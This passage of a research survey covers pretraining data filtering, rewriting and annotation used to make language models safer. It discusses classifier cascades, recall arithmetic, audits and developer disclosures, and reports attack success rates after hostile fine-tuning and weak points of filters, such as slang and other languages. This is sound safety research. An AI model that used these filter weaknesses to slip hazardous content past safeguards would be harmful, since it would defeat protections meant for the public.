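Minder and colleagues inserted first-person comments into every harmful document (those that scored 3 or more) and into an equal amount of harmless text. A language model wrote each comment by applying a constitution of 35 principles to the text before the insertion point. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training data.

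The researchers then trained models of 3 billion parameters with and without the comments and fine-tuned them all the same way. The models trained on the comments from the start followed the constitution more closely than an untreated model or one trained without the harmful documents. In moral dilemmas, they chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the untreated model, but this reduction appeared only when the fine-tuning examples were in the same style as the comments.

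Minder and colleagues used smaller models to test which parts of the method mattered. When they kept the harmful documents as context but stopped training the model to predict them, it followed the constitution hardly better than an untreated model. This fits the idea that a model learns more from criticism if it also learns the thing criticised. Rewriting may therefore be less effective, because it discards the original wording. Third-person comments and plain summaries, which resemble a rewrite more than first-person comments do, did equally little to make the model follow the constitution, though they slightly improved its resistance to attack.

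No experiment has compared comments with rewriting on the same corpus, though Minder and colleagues included SafeLM in their tests. It resisted attacks better than their small models but unsurprisingly had the lowest score for following the constitution, since it had never trained on it.

Li, Tang and colleagues add a verdict after every passage of up to about 100 words. A small classifier marks the passage safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, names the kind of harm. An unsafe verdict comes with a signal to stop, so the model learns to judge its own writing and stop when it is unsafe. They criticise SafeLM's randomly placed tags because a tag may come before the text it is supposed to mark. In their artificial world, the best result in their comparison came from deleting the harmful statements and adding verdicts to the rest, which reduced the two attack success rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75%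 accuracy on safe questions.

However, the protection depends on the developer keeping control of the model. In the main experiments, which used 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on real web text, the developer mixed a few examples from the model's original instruction tuning into any later fine-tuning and prompted the model to begin with a verdict. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can omit both measures, and without them the attack success rate after hostile fine-tuning rose from 7% to 79.5%.

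All these methods train the model on the original words, so they need the deletion step at least as much as rewriting does. If that step misses a muddled procedure, rewriting might make it clearer, but adding a comment won't. These methods also suit texts whose wording is valuable, such as speeches, letters and novels. For a forum rant that nobody needs to quote, rewriting has the advantage that the model is never trained to produce the abuse.

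Generating comments takes a lot of compute, even though they are short. Minder and colleagues used about 13,000 GPU-hours to generate theirs, roughly twice what it took to pretrain one of their 3-billion-parameter models. The ratio would be lower for a larger model trained on the same text, because pretraining would take more compute and generating the comments would not.

### When to introduce the rewritten text

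Sam and colleagues tested whether it matters when rewritten text and refusals are introduced in training. They used the datasets from the SafeLM recipe to train models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They added this material to the safe text at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never.

With ordinary sampling, a delayed start produced the safest models straight after pretraining, and the 20% start did best after fine-tuning on school mathematics. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was generally best, but models with a 20% or 60% start were much more resistant to prompts that a program had optimised against each model. Timing made no clear difference to resistance to such prompts with ordinary sampling.

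Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may learn safety lessons more deeply once it has a stable grasp of language, but that SafeBeam depends on a strong association between the tags and unsafe text, which takes longer to build. The models that started training on rewritten text earlier also trained on more of it, so timing and quantity varied together. But more rewritten text was not consistently better, which suggests that timing has its own effect.

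Using rewritten text from the start of training may also improve a model's knowledge. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, a model trained this way scored 12.7%, while one that saw only safe text scored 6.0%. Maini and colleagues found no such benefit on the same quiz, where their model scored 34.6% with safe text alone and 33.0% after they added rewritten text. These results do not establish that rewriting preserves facts that filtering would lose, though the idea is plausible.

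Minder and colleagues found a stronger case for starting early, though it seems to apply to values more than to resistance to attack. Comments added only in the last stage of pretraining protected against attacks at least as well as comments added from the beginning, but they hardly changed how well the model followed the constitution and didn't improve its choices in moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in the smaller models to 19 in the larger ones.

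A reasonable schedule would introduce rewritten text within the first fifth of training. Deletion should run from the start of training to the end, because Rathi and Radford found that starting late made it far less effective.

### Replacing dangerous facts with false ones

If a model might guess what was deleted, a developer might prefer to replace the deleted text with something false. O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance*. Earlier work at Anthropic had changed a model's beliefs by training it on synthetic documents, and O'Brien and colleagues hoped that teaching a model false biology would protect it better than leaving the biology out.

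Researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite a set of scientific papers in two ways. The weak version changed advanced details but still looked plausible to someone outside the field. The strong version was close to nonsense, with constant references to school-level cell biology. The researchers then mixed the rewritten papers into the final phase of training.

The false documents gave no convincing advantage over deletion alone. When the researchers later fine-tuned the models on real papers, the false documents seemed to slow the relearning of biology slightly, at least on multiple-choice questions. On other tests, they were more likely to raise the filtered models' scores for proxy knowledge than to lower them. A similar attempt with the SafeLM models, using incompetent answers to harmful requests, was also largely ineffective.

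O'Brien and colleagues offer two speculative explanations. One is that biological-sounding text made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit weaknesses in the tests. The biology benchmark does have weaknesses, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. But the researchers had removed many of the easily guessed questions, and the one sign of improvement came on multiple-choice questions, where guessing should help most, so this explanation is probably incomplete.

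The other explanation is that Claude altered each document separately, so the falsehoods did not form a coherent belief. If one false memoir puts the magician's mirror on the ceiling and another puts it under the stage, a model trained on both has no consistent location to learn, but it still learns from both that there is a mirror.

The researchers conclude that further attempts may need much more carefully designed documents. But to keep the falsehoods consistent across a corpus, a developer would probably need a master list pairing each dangerous fact with its replacement, and that list would be more hazardous than most of the documents it was meant to protect.

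## Designing the classifier tiers

A hybrid pipeline can delete or rewrite only the passages that its classifiers find, and the most accurate classifiers use too much compute to process a whole corpus. Developers therefore arrange classifiers in a cascade, in which an early tier that uses little compute passes doubtful text to a later tier that uses more. The early tier must miss very little, because later tiers check only the text it passes on. It can raise many false alarms, since a later tier can clear them.

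### A blocklist, then a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* describes a cascade for hazardous text in unusual detail. Its first tier is a blocklist of 6,178 terms. To compile it, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B extract scientific keywords from 15,231 papers that contained proxy knowledge. The model then checked whether each keyword on its own was relevant to biological risk, and the researchers dropped terms too common in ordinary biology papers.

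A program looks for these terms in every document. Documents with fewer than two stay in the corpus with no further check. About 92% of the documents in the main training phase passed this way, and the step used almost no compute because looking up words needs no GPU.

The second tier is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned to recognise proxy knowledge. About a third of the 198,184 training documents contained it. The original examples were nearly all scientific papers, so the researchers had a language model rewrite many of them as articles, lecture transcripts and exams. They also added about 60,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged and Llama had labelled. The harmless examples included papers on general biology and computer security, which made it harder for the classifier to do well by flagging everything technical.

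ModernBERT can process at most 8,192 tokens at once, so the filter splits longer documents into chunks and deletes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. This catches a hazardous appendix at the end of a long, otherwise harmless text, but it also makes harmless documents more likely to be deleted the longer they are. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of harmless chunks, and its errors were independent, the filter would delete 2% of harmless one-chunk documents but 23% of harmless books with 13 chunks. A pipeline that deletes passages instead of whole documents would lose only part of each of those books.

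The threshold was 0.0105, so the filter deleted a document even when the classifier gave it only about a 1% probability of containing proxy knowledge. The researchers chose this value because it removed about 5% of the documents in the final training phase, and they deliberately did little tuning. At a threshold of 0.5, the same classifier removed 2%. Their "strong" filter used the blocklist alone, deleting every document with two or more of the terms, and it reduced the models' proxy knowledge about as much as the two-tier versions did.

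Building the two-tier filter and applying it to all the training data took 0.83% as much compute as training the model. Half of that went to rewriting papers as training examples for the classifier. Running the classifier over the flagged documents took about 0.25% of the model's training compute. A developer who reuses a finished filter would therefore need much less compute than the full 0.83%.

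### What the accuracy figures cover

The blocklist's recall was about 98% on two test sets. Its precision was 58% on a set of scientific papers and their rewritten versions, and 44% when the researchers added web documents. Neither precision figure applies to the web, because more than a third of the test documents contained proxy knowledge, a far higher share than in a real corpus. Of roughly 75,000 web documents that the blocklist flagged, Llama classified only about 8,500 as containing proxy knowledge, so the blocklist's precision on the web is probably closer to 11%.

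The 98% recall figure has a more serious limitation, because every web document in the test had already triggered the blocklist and so could not be missed. The figure therefore measures how well the blocklist catches papers like those it was built from, along with rewrites of those papers. Recall might be much lower for a forum post that describes the same work in slang, or for a page in another language.

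O'Brien and colleagues did not measure either tier's accuracy on the actual corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. They infer that recall was high enough from the finished models' near-chance scores on some of the biology tests. This inference is reasonable for the facts in those tests, but weaker for hazardous facts the tests leave out.

They also looked at some of the documents that both tiers had flagged. These included an article about a basketball tournament cancelled during the COVID-19 pandemic, a news report on oil prices, a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering, and a French translation exercise that mentioned drought monitoring. Most of the deleted documents they examined from StackExchange, a collection of question-and-answer sites, seemed to have been deleted by mistake. The researchers suspect that translation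 exercises confused the classifier because its training text was all in English. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists the web's many languages among the difficulties of filtering.

### A better test score and a worse filter

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two of them use a constitution, which here means a set of written rules about what to flag.

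| Method | How it finds harmful text | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted constitutional classifier | A large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, applies the constitution in its prompt | Very high |
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | A small language model learns from labelled examples | Moderate |
| Holdout loss | Two models predict the text, one of them specialised in harmful documents | Very high |
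| FastText | A simple classifier learns which words and pairs of words mark harmful text | Very low |
| Named-entity matching | A program measures how densely a text mentions names on a list | Lowest |

They tried two versions of the prompted classifier, with constitutions that focused on different aspects of the subject, and two ways of specialising the model for holdout loss. That method exploits the way a model predicts familiar kinds of text more easily:

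*s*(*x*) = *L*₀(*x*) − *L*ₕ(*x*)

Here *L*₀(*x*) is the average loss of an ordinary model on document *x*, and *L*ₕ(*x*) is that of the model specialised in harmful text. A high score means the specialised model predicts the document much better than the ordinary one, so the document probably resembles the harmful text. The drawback is that the developer has to create and guard a model specialised in the material the developer is trying to contain.

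The researchers had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. A version of the model without safety training produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a benchmark for weapons-related proxy knowledge. The prompted constitutional classifier did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned classifier with 0.94.

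Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole corpus would have used too much compute, so the researchers ran the small classifier on everything and tried adding a second check. Also flagging text by named entities brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the small classifier already caught most of that text. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step was worse. Models trained on text filtered this way did slightly better on weapons-related questions than models trained on unfiltered text, whereas the small classifier alone reduced those scores. The researchers therefore used only the small classifier.

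They suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test, which were all tidy answers from the same family of models. A real corpus contains methods sections, forum arguments, badly scanned books and pages that mention a dangerous subject in passing. They also suspect that harm is too nuanced to define in a prompt, and that fine-tuning works better because the classifier learns from labelled examples. Both explanations could be true, and both are reasons to collect and label real text.

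The second tier in a cascade can normally clear text that the first tier flagged, but it can't flag anything new. If this cascade worked that way, every hazardous document that Claude wrongly cleared went back into the training data. A second tier can therefore improve precision while lowering recall, even when it looks more accurate than the first.

F1 also depends on how common harmful text is in the test set. If half the test documents are harmful and a classifier labels 96% of each kind correctly, its F1 is 0.96. In a corpus where one document in 1,000 is harmful, the same classifier would flag about 42 harmless documents for every harmful one it flags.

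Work on text quality shows the same gap between test scores and usefulness. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes two classifiers for finding useful factual documents, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. They had similar test scores but ranked documents very differently. Adding documents that the larger classifier scored above 0.8 improved the trained model most consistently, so the smaller one had been rejecting good text. Running the larger classifier on everything would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, so the developers built a cascade that kept about 95% of the relevant documents using less than a tenth of the compute.

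The larger classifier worked better in that project and worse in Anthropic's, and the test scores would not have predicted either result. The surest way to choose between filters is to train small models on the text each one keeps. Test scores are also less informative when the labels come from a language model. Mendu and colleagues trained a classifier that scored an F1 of 0.85 against labels from a GPT-4o prompt, but the prompt itself scored only 0.83 against human experts.

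### What gets through two tiers

Suppose a two-tier cascade filters a corpus of 1,000,000 documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous. The first tier, a blocklist, catches 98% of the hazardous documents and also flags 8% of the benign ones. The second tier, a classifier, catches 95% of the hazardous documents that reach it and wrongly flags 2% of the benign ones.

| Stage | Hazardous documents | Benign documents |
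|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged by tier one | 980 | 79,920 |
| Flagged by tier two and deleted | 931 | 1,598 |
| Left in the corpus | 69 | 997,402 |

The blocklist alone would have deleted about 82 benign documents for every hazardous one. The classifier reduces that to fewer than two, but it wrongly clears 49 hazardous documents. Overall recall is 93.1%, the product of the two tiers' recall rates, and precision is 37%. Improving the classifier could recover those 49 documents, but not the 20 that the blocklist missed.

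These figures are per document, but a developer cares about facts, and a fact usually appears in more than one document. If a fact appears in 50 documents and the filter catches each one independently with 98% probability, the chance that it catches all of them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. At the cascade's 93.1% recall, that chance falls below 3%, and three or four copies of the fact survive on average.

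Real errors are not independent. If the 50 documents are exact copies, a consistent classifier treats them all alike, so the fact disappears completely 98% of the time and all 50 copies survive the other 2%. On average one copy survives, the same as with independent errors. A few surviving copies may also be too few for a model to learn the fact. Still, high document recall does not guarantee that any particular fact is gone, and a fact that many writers explain in their own words is the hardest to remove.

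### Why one severity score sends text the wrong way

Maini and colleagues used a single severity scale on which hate speech and instructions for harmful acts both score 5, although a hybrid pipeline should rewrite the hate speech and delete the instructions. No threshold can separate them, as some texts about a stage illusion illustrate. Each text has a hazard score and a stance score, and its severity score is the higher of the two, so the same severity can come from either one.

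| Text | Hazard | Stance | Severity | Correct treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite workshop notes with the full plan | 5 | 0 | 5 | Delete the plan |
| Polite notes with one useful measurement | 2 | 0 | 2 | Delete the measurement |
| A memoir that sneers at the audience but explains nothing | 0 | 5 | 5 | Rewrite |
| A friendly review | 0 | 0 | 0 | Keep |

If the pipeline deletes everything that scores 5, it loses the memoir, but if it rewrites everything that scores 5, it sends the plan to the rewriter. Adding the two scores doesn't help, because the plan and the memoir both total 5. Counting hazard double raises the plan to 10, but the measurement scores only 4, below the memoir's 5, so any cutoff low enough to delete the measurement would also delete the memoir. Counting hazard six times would keep every combination distinct, but it would be a roundabout way of recording two scores.

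Each classifier needs its own constitution. For the illusion, the hazard classifier's rules might be to flag any passage that gives the size, angle or position of a hidden part, pass any that says only that a hidden part exists, and ignore the writer's tone. The stance classifier's rules might be to flag any passage that invites readers to share the magician's contempt, pass any that only reports the contempt, and ignore whether the passage explains the illusion.

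The training examples must also keep tone from predicting danger. A hazard classifier that trains only on sinister manuals and cheerful recipes could do well just by detecting sinister language. It should also train on hateful text with no technical content, labelled harmless, and on courteous papers that contain a hazardous method. A curator could then test it on pairs of texts that give the same details in different tones, which should receive nearly the same hazard score.

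Producing both scores need not take twice the compute of producing one. Mendu and colleagues used one network with five outputs, one for each kind of harm, so each page went through it only once. Hazard and stance could share a network in the same way, but tone might then influence the hazard score, which is another reason to run the paired test.

### A design for a hybrid pipeline

The design below combines methods that researchers have already used on large corpora with steps that nobody appears to have tried in this setting.

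| Step | Established practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Group near-copies | Removing duplicates before training | Giving every near-copy the same hazard decision |
| Screen all text for hazard | A cheap tier with high recall | Adding a small classifier to catch what a blocklist misses |
| Score the flagged text for hazard | A fine-tuned classifier that works in chunks | Locating the hazardous passage within each chunk |
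| Delete hazardous and doubtful passages | A low threshold that deletes too much on purpose | A separate band for doubtful text |
| Score all the remaining text for stance | Filters for toxic text | Using stance only to choose between keeping and rewriting |
| Audit the results | Human checks of samples | Checks that concentrate on text just below the threshold |

The pipeline deletes hazardous detail first because the rewriter must not receive it. The stance classifier then has to process everything that survives deletion, including the roughly nine-tenths of documents that a hazard blocklist passes without further checks. A page of abuse may contain no scientific terms, so scoring stance only for documents that the hazard screen flagged would miss most of the text that needs rewriting. The stance classifier therefore needs its own first tier that uses little compute.

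Two thresholds can define the band of doubtful text. For example, a pipeline might delete passages that score above 0.6 for hazard, keep those below 0.1, and send the rest to a larger model that applies the constitution. If that model's result is also unclear, the pipeline deletes the passage. These numbers are arbitrary, and the right ones depend on the classifier and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. They don't transfer between filters. Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.939, almost 90 times the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because their classifier produced scores on a different scale.

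Since a similar second step failed in Anthropic's experiment, the larger model should not be allowed to clear passages until it has proved reliable on real web text. Until then, it is safer to delete everything in the doubtful band. But text whose stance is doubtful keeps its original wording by default.

*DETER* used one set of scores both to remove about 20% of its corpus as medical text and to select only the highest-scoring 5% to train the model against. It did not test how classifier errors affect the result, although the model loses any harmless document in that 5% and also trains against its content.

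### Auditing what the filter keeps

Checking samples by hand is already normal in quality filtering. *CuraWeb* (2026), a method for cleaning web text, measured the precision of each filtering rule on sampled pages, using a language model's labels and manual checks. It dropped five rules that had low precision or were likely to remove too much specialised text. The remaining rules had an overall precision of 90% on the sample.

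Chen and colleagues also reviewed samples of flagged text and found that they matched what the filter was meant to remove. Reviewing flagged text can reveal false alarms but not misses, which are in the text the filter kept.

Random sampling rarely finds the hazardous documents that a classifier missed. In the invented corpus, 69 hazardous documents remain among 997,471, so an auditor who read 500 of those at random would have about a 3% chance of finding even one. If 40 of the 69 scored just below the classifier's threshold, in a band of 2,000 documents, a random sample of 500 from that band would contain about ten of them. That would be enough to show that the threshold is too high and to provide new training examples.

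An audit near the threshold still can't find text that the classifier scored confidently as harmless, or the 20 documents that never got past the blocklist. Auditors should therefore also sample every score band and every route through the pipeline, including text that the first tier passed. They can estimate the total number of misses by multiplying the size of each band by the share of its sample that is hazardous:

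*M* = Σ *N*ᵦ · *h*ᵦ / *n*ᵦ

In this formula, *N*ᵦ is the number of documents the pipeline kept in band *b*, *n*ᵦ is the number the auditors read, and *h*ᵦ is the number they found hazardous. The estimate will be rough for the large, low-scoring bands, where the auditors may read thousands of documents without finding a hazardous one.

A search engine offers another way to find misses. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* traced what had happened to pages that ranked in the top five search results and were useful for factual questions. The final selection had kept 35% of them, the filters had discarded 24%, and 41% had never been in the raw corpus. The goal there was to keep such pages, but a curator could use the same test to check whether hazardous pages had been removed. The curator would search for answers to proxy questions, find the resulting pages in the raw corpus, and count how many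 the hazard filter had left in. This would measure recall on real web pages without depending on the filter's own vocabulary, but only for subjects on which someone has written questions.

Mendu and colleagues offer a useful model for building a general test set. They had GPT-4o apply a deliberately broad prompt to a million random web pages, which left about 50,000 candidates. They sampled these across topics and added some unrelated pages to get the 491 that their specialists labelled. This spares the specialists from reading thousands of irrelevant pages, but the set will lack any kind of harmful page that the broad prompt misses. The prompt missed none of about 200 known examples, but even if those had been a random sample, a prompt with a true miss rate of 1.5% would have about a 1 in 20 chance of catching them all.

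### What developers disclose

Anthropic's account of its filter is the most detailed of the developers' disclosures discussed here. Chen and colleagues describe their methods, the test documents, the threshold and an experiment that went wrong, but they don't give the share of the corpus that the filter removed. The work was experimental, and it isn't clear from their account which of Anthropic's released models, if any, used the filter.

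OpenAI has disclosed less about how its filters work. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. The passage gives no figures for the filters' accuracy or the amount of material removed. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), an OpenAI study of how attackers might misuse gpt-oss, adds that the company cut several biology datasets by about half. If it chose the documents at random, this would have made facts rarer without removing many of them, since a fact that appears in 50 documents would almost certainly remain in at least one.

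OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes screening training data with safety classifiers and the company's Moderation API, a service that detects harmful content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the EU market, covers the removal of illegal content in two sentences. The measures "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. A filter for illegal content has a different target from a hazard filter, because a published methods paper can be legal and still contain a hazardous procedure. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's better alignment partly to changes in the composition of its pretraining data, which suggests that the company now also curates text for its effect on behaviour.

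Reflection AI reports that it removed near-duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content from the corpus for Beam. It leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work, so Beam probably had no dedicated filter for weapons-relevant text. Such a filter matters more for an open-weight model like Beam, because anyone can train away its refusals.

In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues complained that none of the leading developers who mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, how they removed it or how they judged success. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive", which she attributed to competition and worries about copyright.

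Security is a better reason for some of the secrecy, since a full blocklist or a detailed labelling guide can itself be hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues themselves withheld the documents they had filtered out. But a developer could safely publish the share of each data source it deleted, the languages its classifiers cover, and their recall and precision on real web pages. That would let outsiders judge whether a filter was likely to work, without revealing what it removes.

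## How much must be deleted: what the filtering experiments show

A hybrid pipeline can keep more useful text if the hazardous core is narrow, because everything outside the core stays in the corpus in some form. The filtering experiments give some idea of how much science a developer has to delete to get a given effect. None of them deleted only weapons-relevant procedures, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of a narrow deletion. *Deep Ignorance*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is the most useful because it compared filters of different widths.

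### Wider and narrower biology filters

The researchers trained each model on 550 billion tokens. The main phase used 500 billion tokens of web text. The final phase used 50 billion, half from the web and half from more specialised sources, mainly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of following instructions. In each phase they applied either the blocklist alone or the blocklist followed by the classifier, and they tried all four combinations.

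The researchers measured proxy knowledge with two tests that are harder to answer by guessing than the standard WMDP biology questions. For the first, they showed three other models the answer options without the questions and dropped the 405 questions that all three still got right, which left 868. In the second, a cloze test, software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

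| Main phase | Final phase | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 56.22% |

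Every filter brought the cloze score down to about chance, but the multiple-choice scores stayed 9 to 12 points above chance. That gap could reflect remaining knowledge or guesswork. General ability held up, and scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test among the four, fell by less than two points with every filter.

The researchers also checked that their filtered models lacked knowledge of the subject and not just training on multiple-choice questions. They trained a filtered model and the unfiltered one further on almost 99,000 such questions. Both gained about two points, so the gap of nearly ten points between them remained.

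The ranking of the four filters means little, because with 868 questions chance alone can move a score by a point or two, and there was only one model for each combination. The more important result is that the four did about equally well, even though in the final phase the two-tier filter deleted only about half as many documents as the blocklist alone. Filtering can apparently be narrower than the broadest version the researchers tried. The classifier spared documents that mention biological terms but that it classified as containing no proxy knowledge. Designers of a hybrid pipeline would want to keep or rewrite many of these.

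The researchers also made a much narrower "extra weak" filter by raising the classifier's threshold to 0.5. It deleted only 0.94% of documents in the main phase and 2.02% in the final one. They released the resulting model, but the online collection of *Deep Ignorance* models marks the model's results "Not Included".

The missing scores for the extra-weak filter would be the most relevant, because the 0.94% it removed is close to what an exact filter would delete. When Llama labelled web documents that the blocklist had flagged, it found proxy knowledge in about 11% of them. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of documents in the main phase, and 11% of that is just under 1%. The extra-weak filter therefore removed about as many documents as contained proxy knowledge by Llama's count, though not necessarily the same ones. If the model trained with this filter also scored near chance, deleting many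 more documents would look unnecessary. The model's weights are public, so another team could test it without training anything.

Even the unfiltered model had only modest knowledge for a filter to remove. It scored about 43% on the harder multiple-choice questions, whereas Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size but was trained on far more text, scored about 65%. A filter that is good enough for a lightly trained model may not be for a commercial one, which is trained on many more copies of each fact.

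### What a 33% reduction means

Anthropic's experiment produced a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of medium-sized models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, and tested them on WMDP questions. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they describe as a relative reduction of 33%. They count only the part of each score above the 25% expected from guessing:

*R* = 1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

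Subtracting chance is sensible, but the same result can be described as three more wrong answers in every hundred. The fraction is also uncertain, because each score has a margin of 0.4 points. Moving the two scores by that much in opposite directions gives a reduction of 25% to 41%.

On the full set of WMDP biology questions, the blocklist-only filter in *Deep Ignorance* lowered accuracy from 52.79% to 39.91%, which by the same formula is a 46% reduction in the above-chance score. On the cloze test, the four filters removed between 84% and all of the above-chance score. In this rough comparison, a filter's apparent success depends more on the choice of test than on which of the four filters is used.

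A relative figure is also a poor guide to how useful the filtered model would be to an attacker. If a model that scored 80% lost a third of its above-chance score, it would still get about 62%. It might lose more than a third, since filtering had a larger effect on larger models in the token-filtering experiments. But nobody has published that measurement for weapons-related text at the size of today's leading models.

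Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in prose, code or general knowledge at the threshold they chose. Mathematics scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others. When they filtered too aggressively, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology. A narrow cut is supposed to avoid that loss, but we cannot tell how narrow theirs was without knowing the share of text removed.

### The dispute between Wei and O'Brien

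Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, gave a less favourable account of filtering on X in 2026. Wei accepted that it has an advantage, since a model without knowledge of a dangerous subject cannot help with it, even if someone gets past its refusals or steals its weights. But Anthropic had found that removing only very specific information, such as text directly about chemical and biological weapons, had relatively little effect on its models' abilities in those fields. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought further progress would probably require removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists. Wei preferred classifiers that check conversations while people use the model, partly because a developer can update them quickly when a new kind of attack appears.

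Wei's short post is the most direct statement by anyone at a leading developer that a narrow cut does not work well, but it gives no figures. The small effect Wei described could be the same size as the 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues reported, which was only 2.9 points, but it isn't clear whether Wei had that experiment in mind.

Kyle O'Brien, who co-led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, replied that outsiders would need to know more before giving up on filtering. They would need to know whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or several tiers, whether its tests resembled textbook questions or were agent tasks designed by experts, and whether it had run these experiments at all or extrapolated from simpler ones. O'Brien agreed that simple filters would struggle with precise cuts, but thought too little was publicly known to tell how precise a filter could be.

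Their disagreement depends largely on why a narrow filter has so little effect. If the filter misses much of the text it is supposed to delete, a better classifier would help, and *Deep Ignorance* calls this a tractable engineering problem. If the model instead works out the missing facts from general chemistry and biology, only wider deletion would help. Wei expects that Anthropic would have to remove a very broad range of science, which fits the second explanation better. The published experiments cannot distinguish the two explanations, because none of them holds recall constant while changing how much neighbouring science the filter removes.

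O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the text it deleted. Replacement can matter because a filter that removes documents on dual-use biology leaves less biology of every kind in the corpus, so the model may get worse at harmless biology too. In *Deep Ignorance*, when the researchers used the classifier in the final phase, they replaced the deleted text with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. O'Brien reported that adding general biology in this way repaired most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

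The published scores are consistent with that. The two models with the classifier in the final phase scored 44.82% and 43.91% on MMLU, and the two with the blocklist alone scored about 43.2%. But the classifier also deleted less, so replacement may not be the reason. Chen and colleagues kept the number of training examples equal by drawing the filtered set from a larger pool. That avoids a shortage of text overall, but not necessarily of biology text.

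A hybrid pipeline also needs text to replace what it deletes, and its rewrites won't provide it. An essay about an extremist's resentments, for example, still contains no science after a language model rewrites it. For each deleted methods paper, the curator should add harmless material from the same broad field.

Replacement doesn't fully answer Wei's concern about usefulness. *Deep Ignorance* checked for harm to legitimate knowledge using high-school and college biology questions, and it left out virology because that subject overlaps with what the filter targets. A model could do well on these questions and still be a poor assistant to a working virologist.

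### Larger models and cleaner categories

With natural text, it is hard to test how much a filter's breadth matters, because classifiers make mistakes. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, largely avoided that problem by using protein language models. Instead of words, these models train on sequences of amino acids, the units that make up proteins. Public databases record which organism each protein comes from, so the researchers could delete a category almost exactly. They built nested filters, the widest of which removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. The narrowest one used in training removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

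They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and tested, among other things, how well each predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest size to the largest, models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Increasing the size did not make up for the missing data, which is evidence against the fear that larger models infer what a filter removes. The evidence is mild because these models are far smaller than leading language models and cannot reason in writing.

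The losses were also uneven. One family of viruses accounted for about 78% of the largest filtered model's loss in predicting viral sequences. For some other families, filtering barely changed predictions about mutations. Filtering tended to affect sequence prediction most where the unfiltered model had predicted well. An average can therefore hide subjects on which deletion had little effect, and the same could be true of an average over WMDP questions.

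These experiments don't settle how narrow a filter can be and still work. The researchers did not train a 3-billion-parameter model with either of their two narrower filters, so there is no comparison at the size where filtering mattered most.

The largest model with published results is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of about 3 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for succeeding. It tried to keep general coding skill. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

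This test measures what a model can do as an agent, which is more relevant to the real concern than a quiz. The model's failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but it still completed about four-fifths of the tasks and did better than its predecessor. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid extending the frontier of cyber capability, which is much easier than making the model useless to attackers.

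The result may be weak evidence about pretraining, however. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the base model may have learned a lot about hacking before the filtering began.

### The cost of relearning

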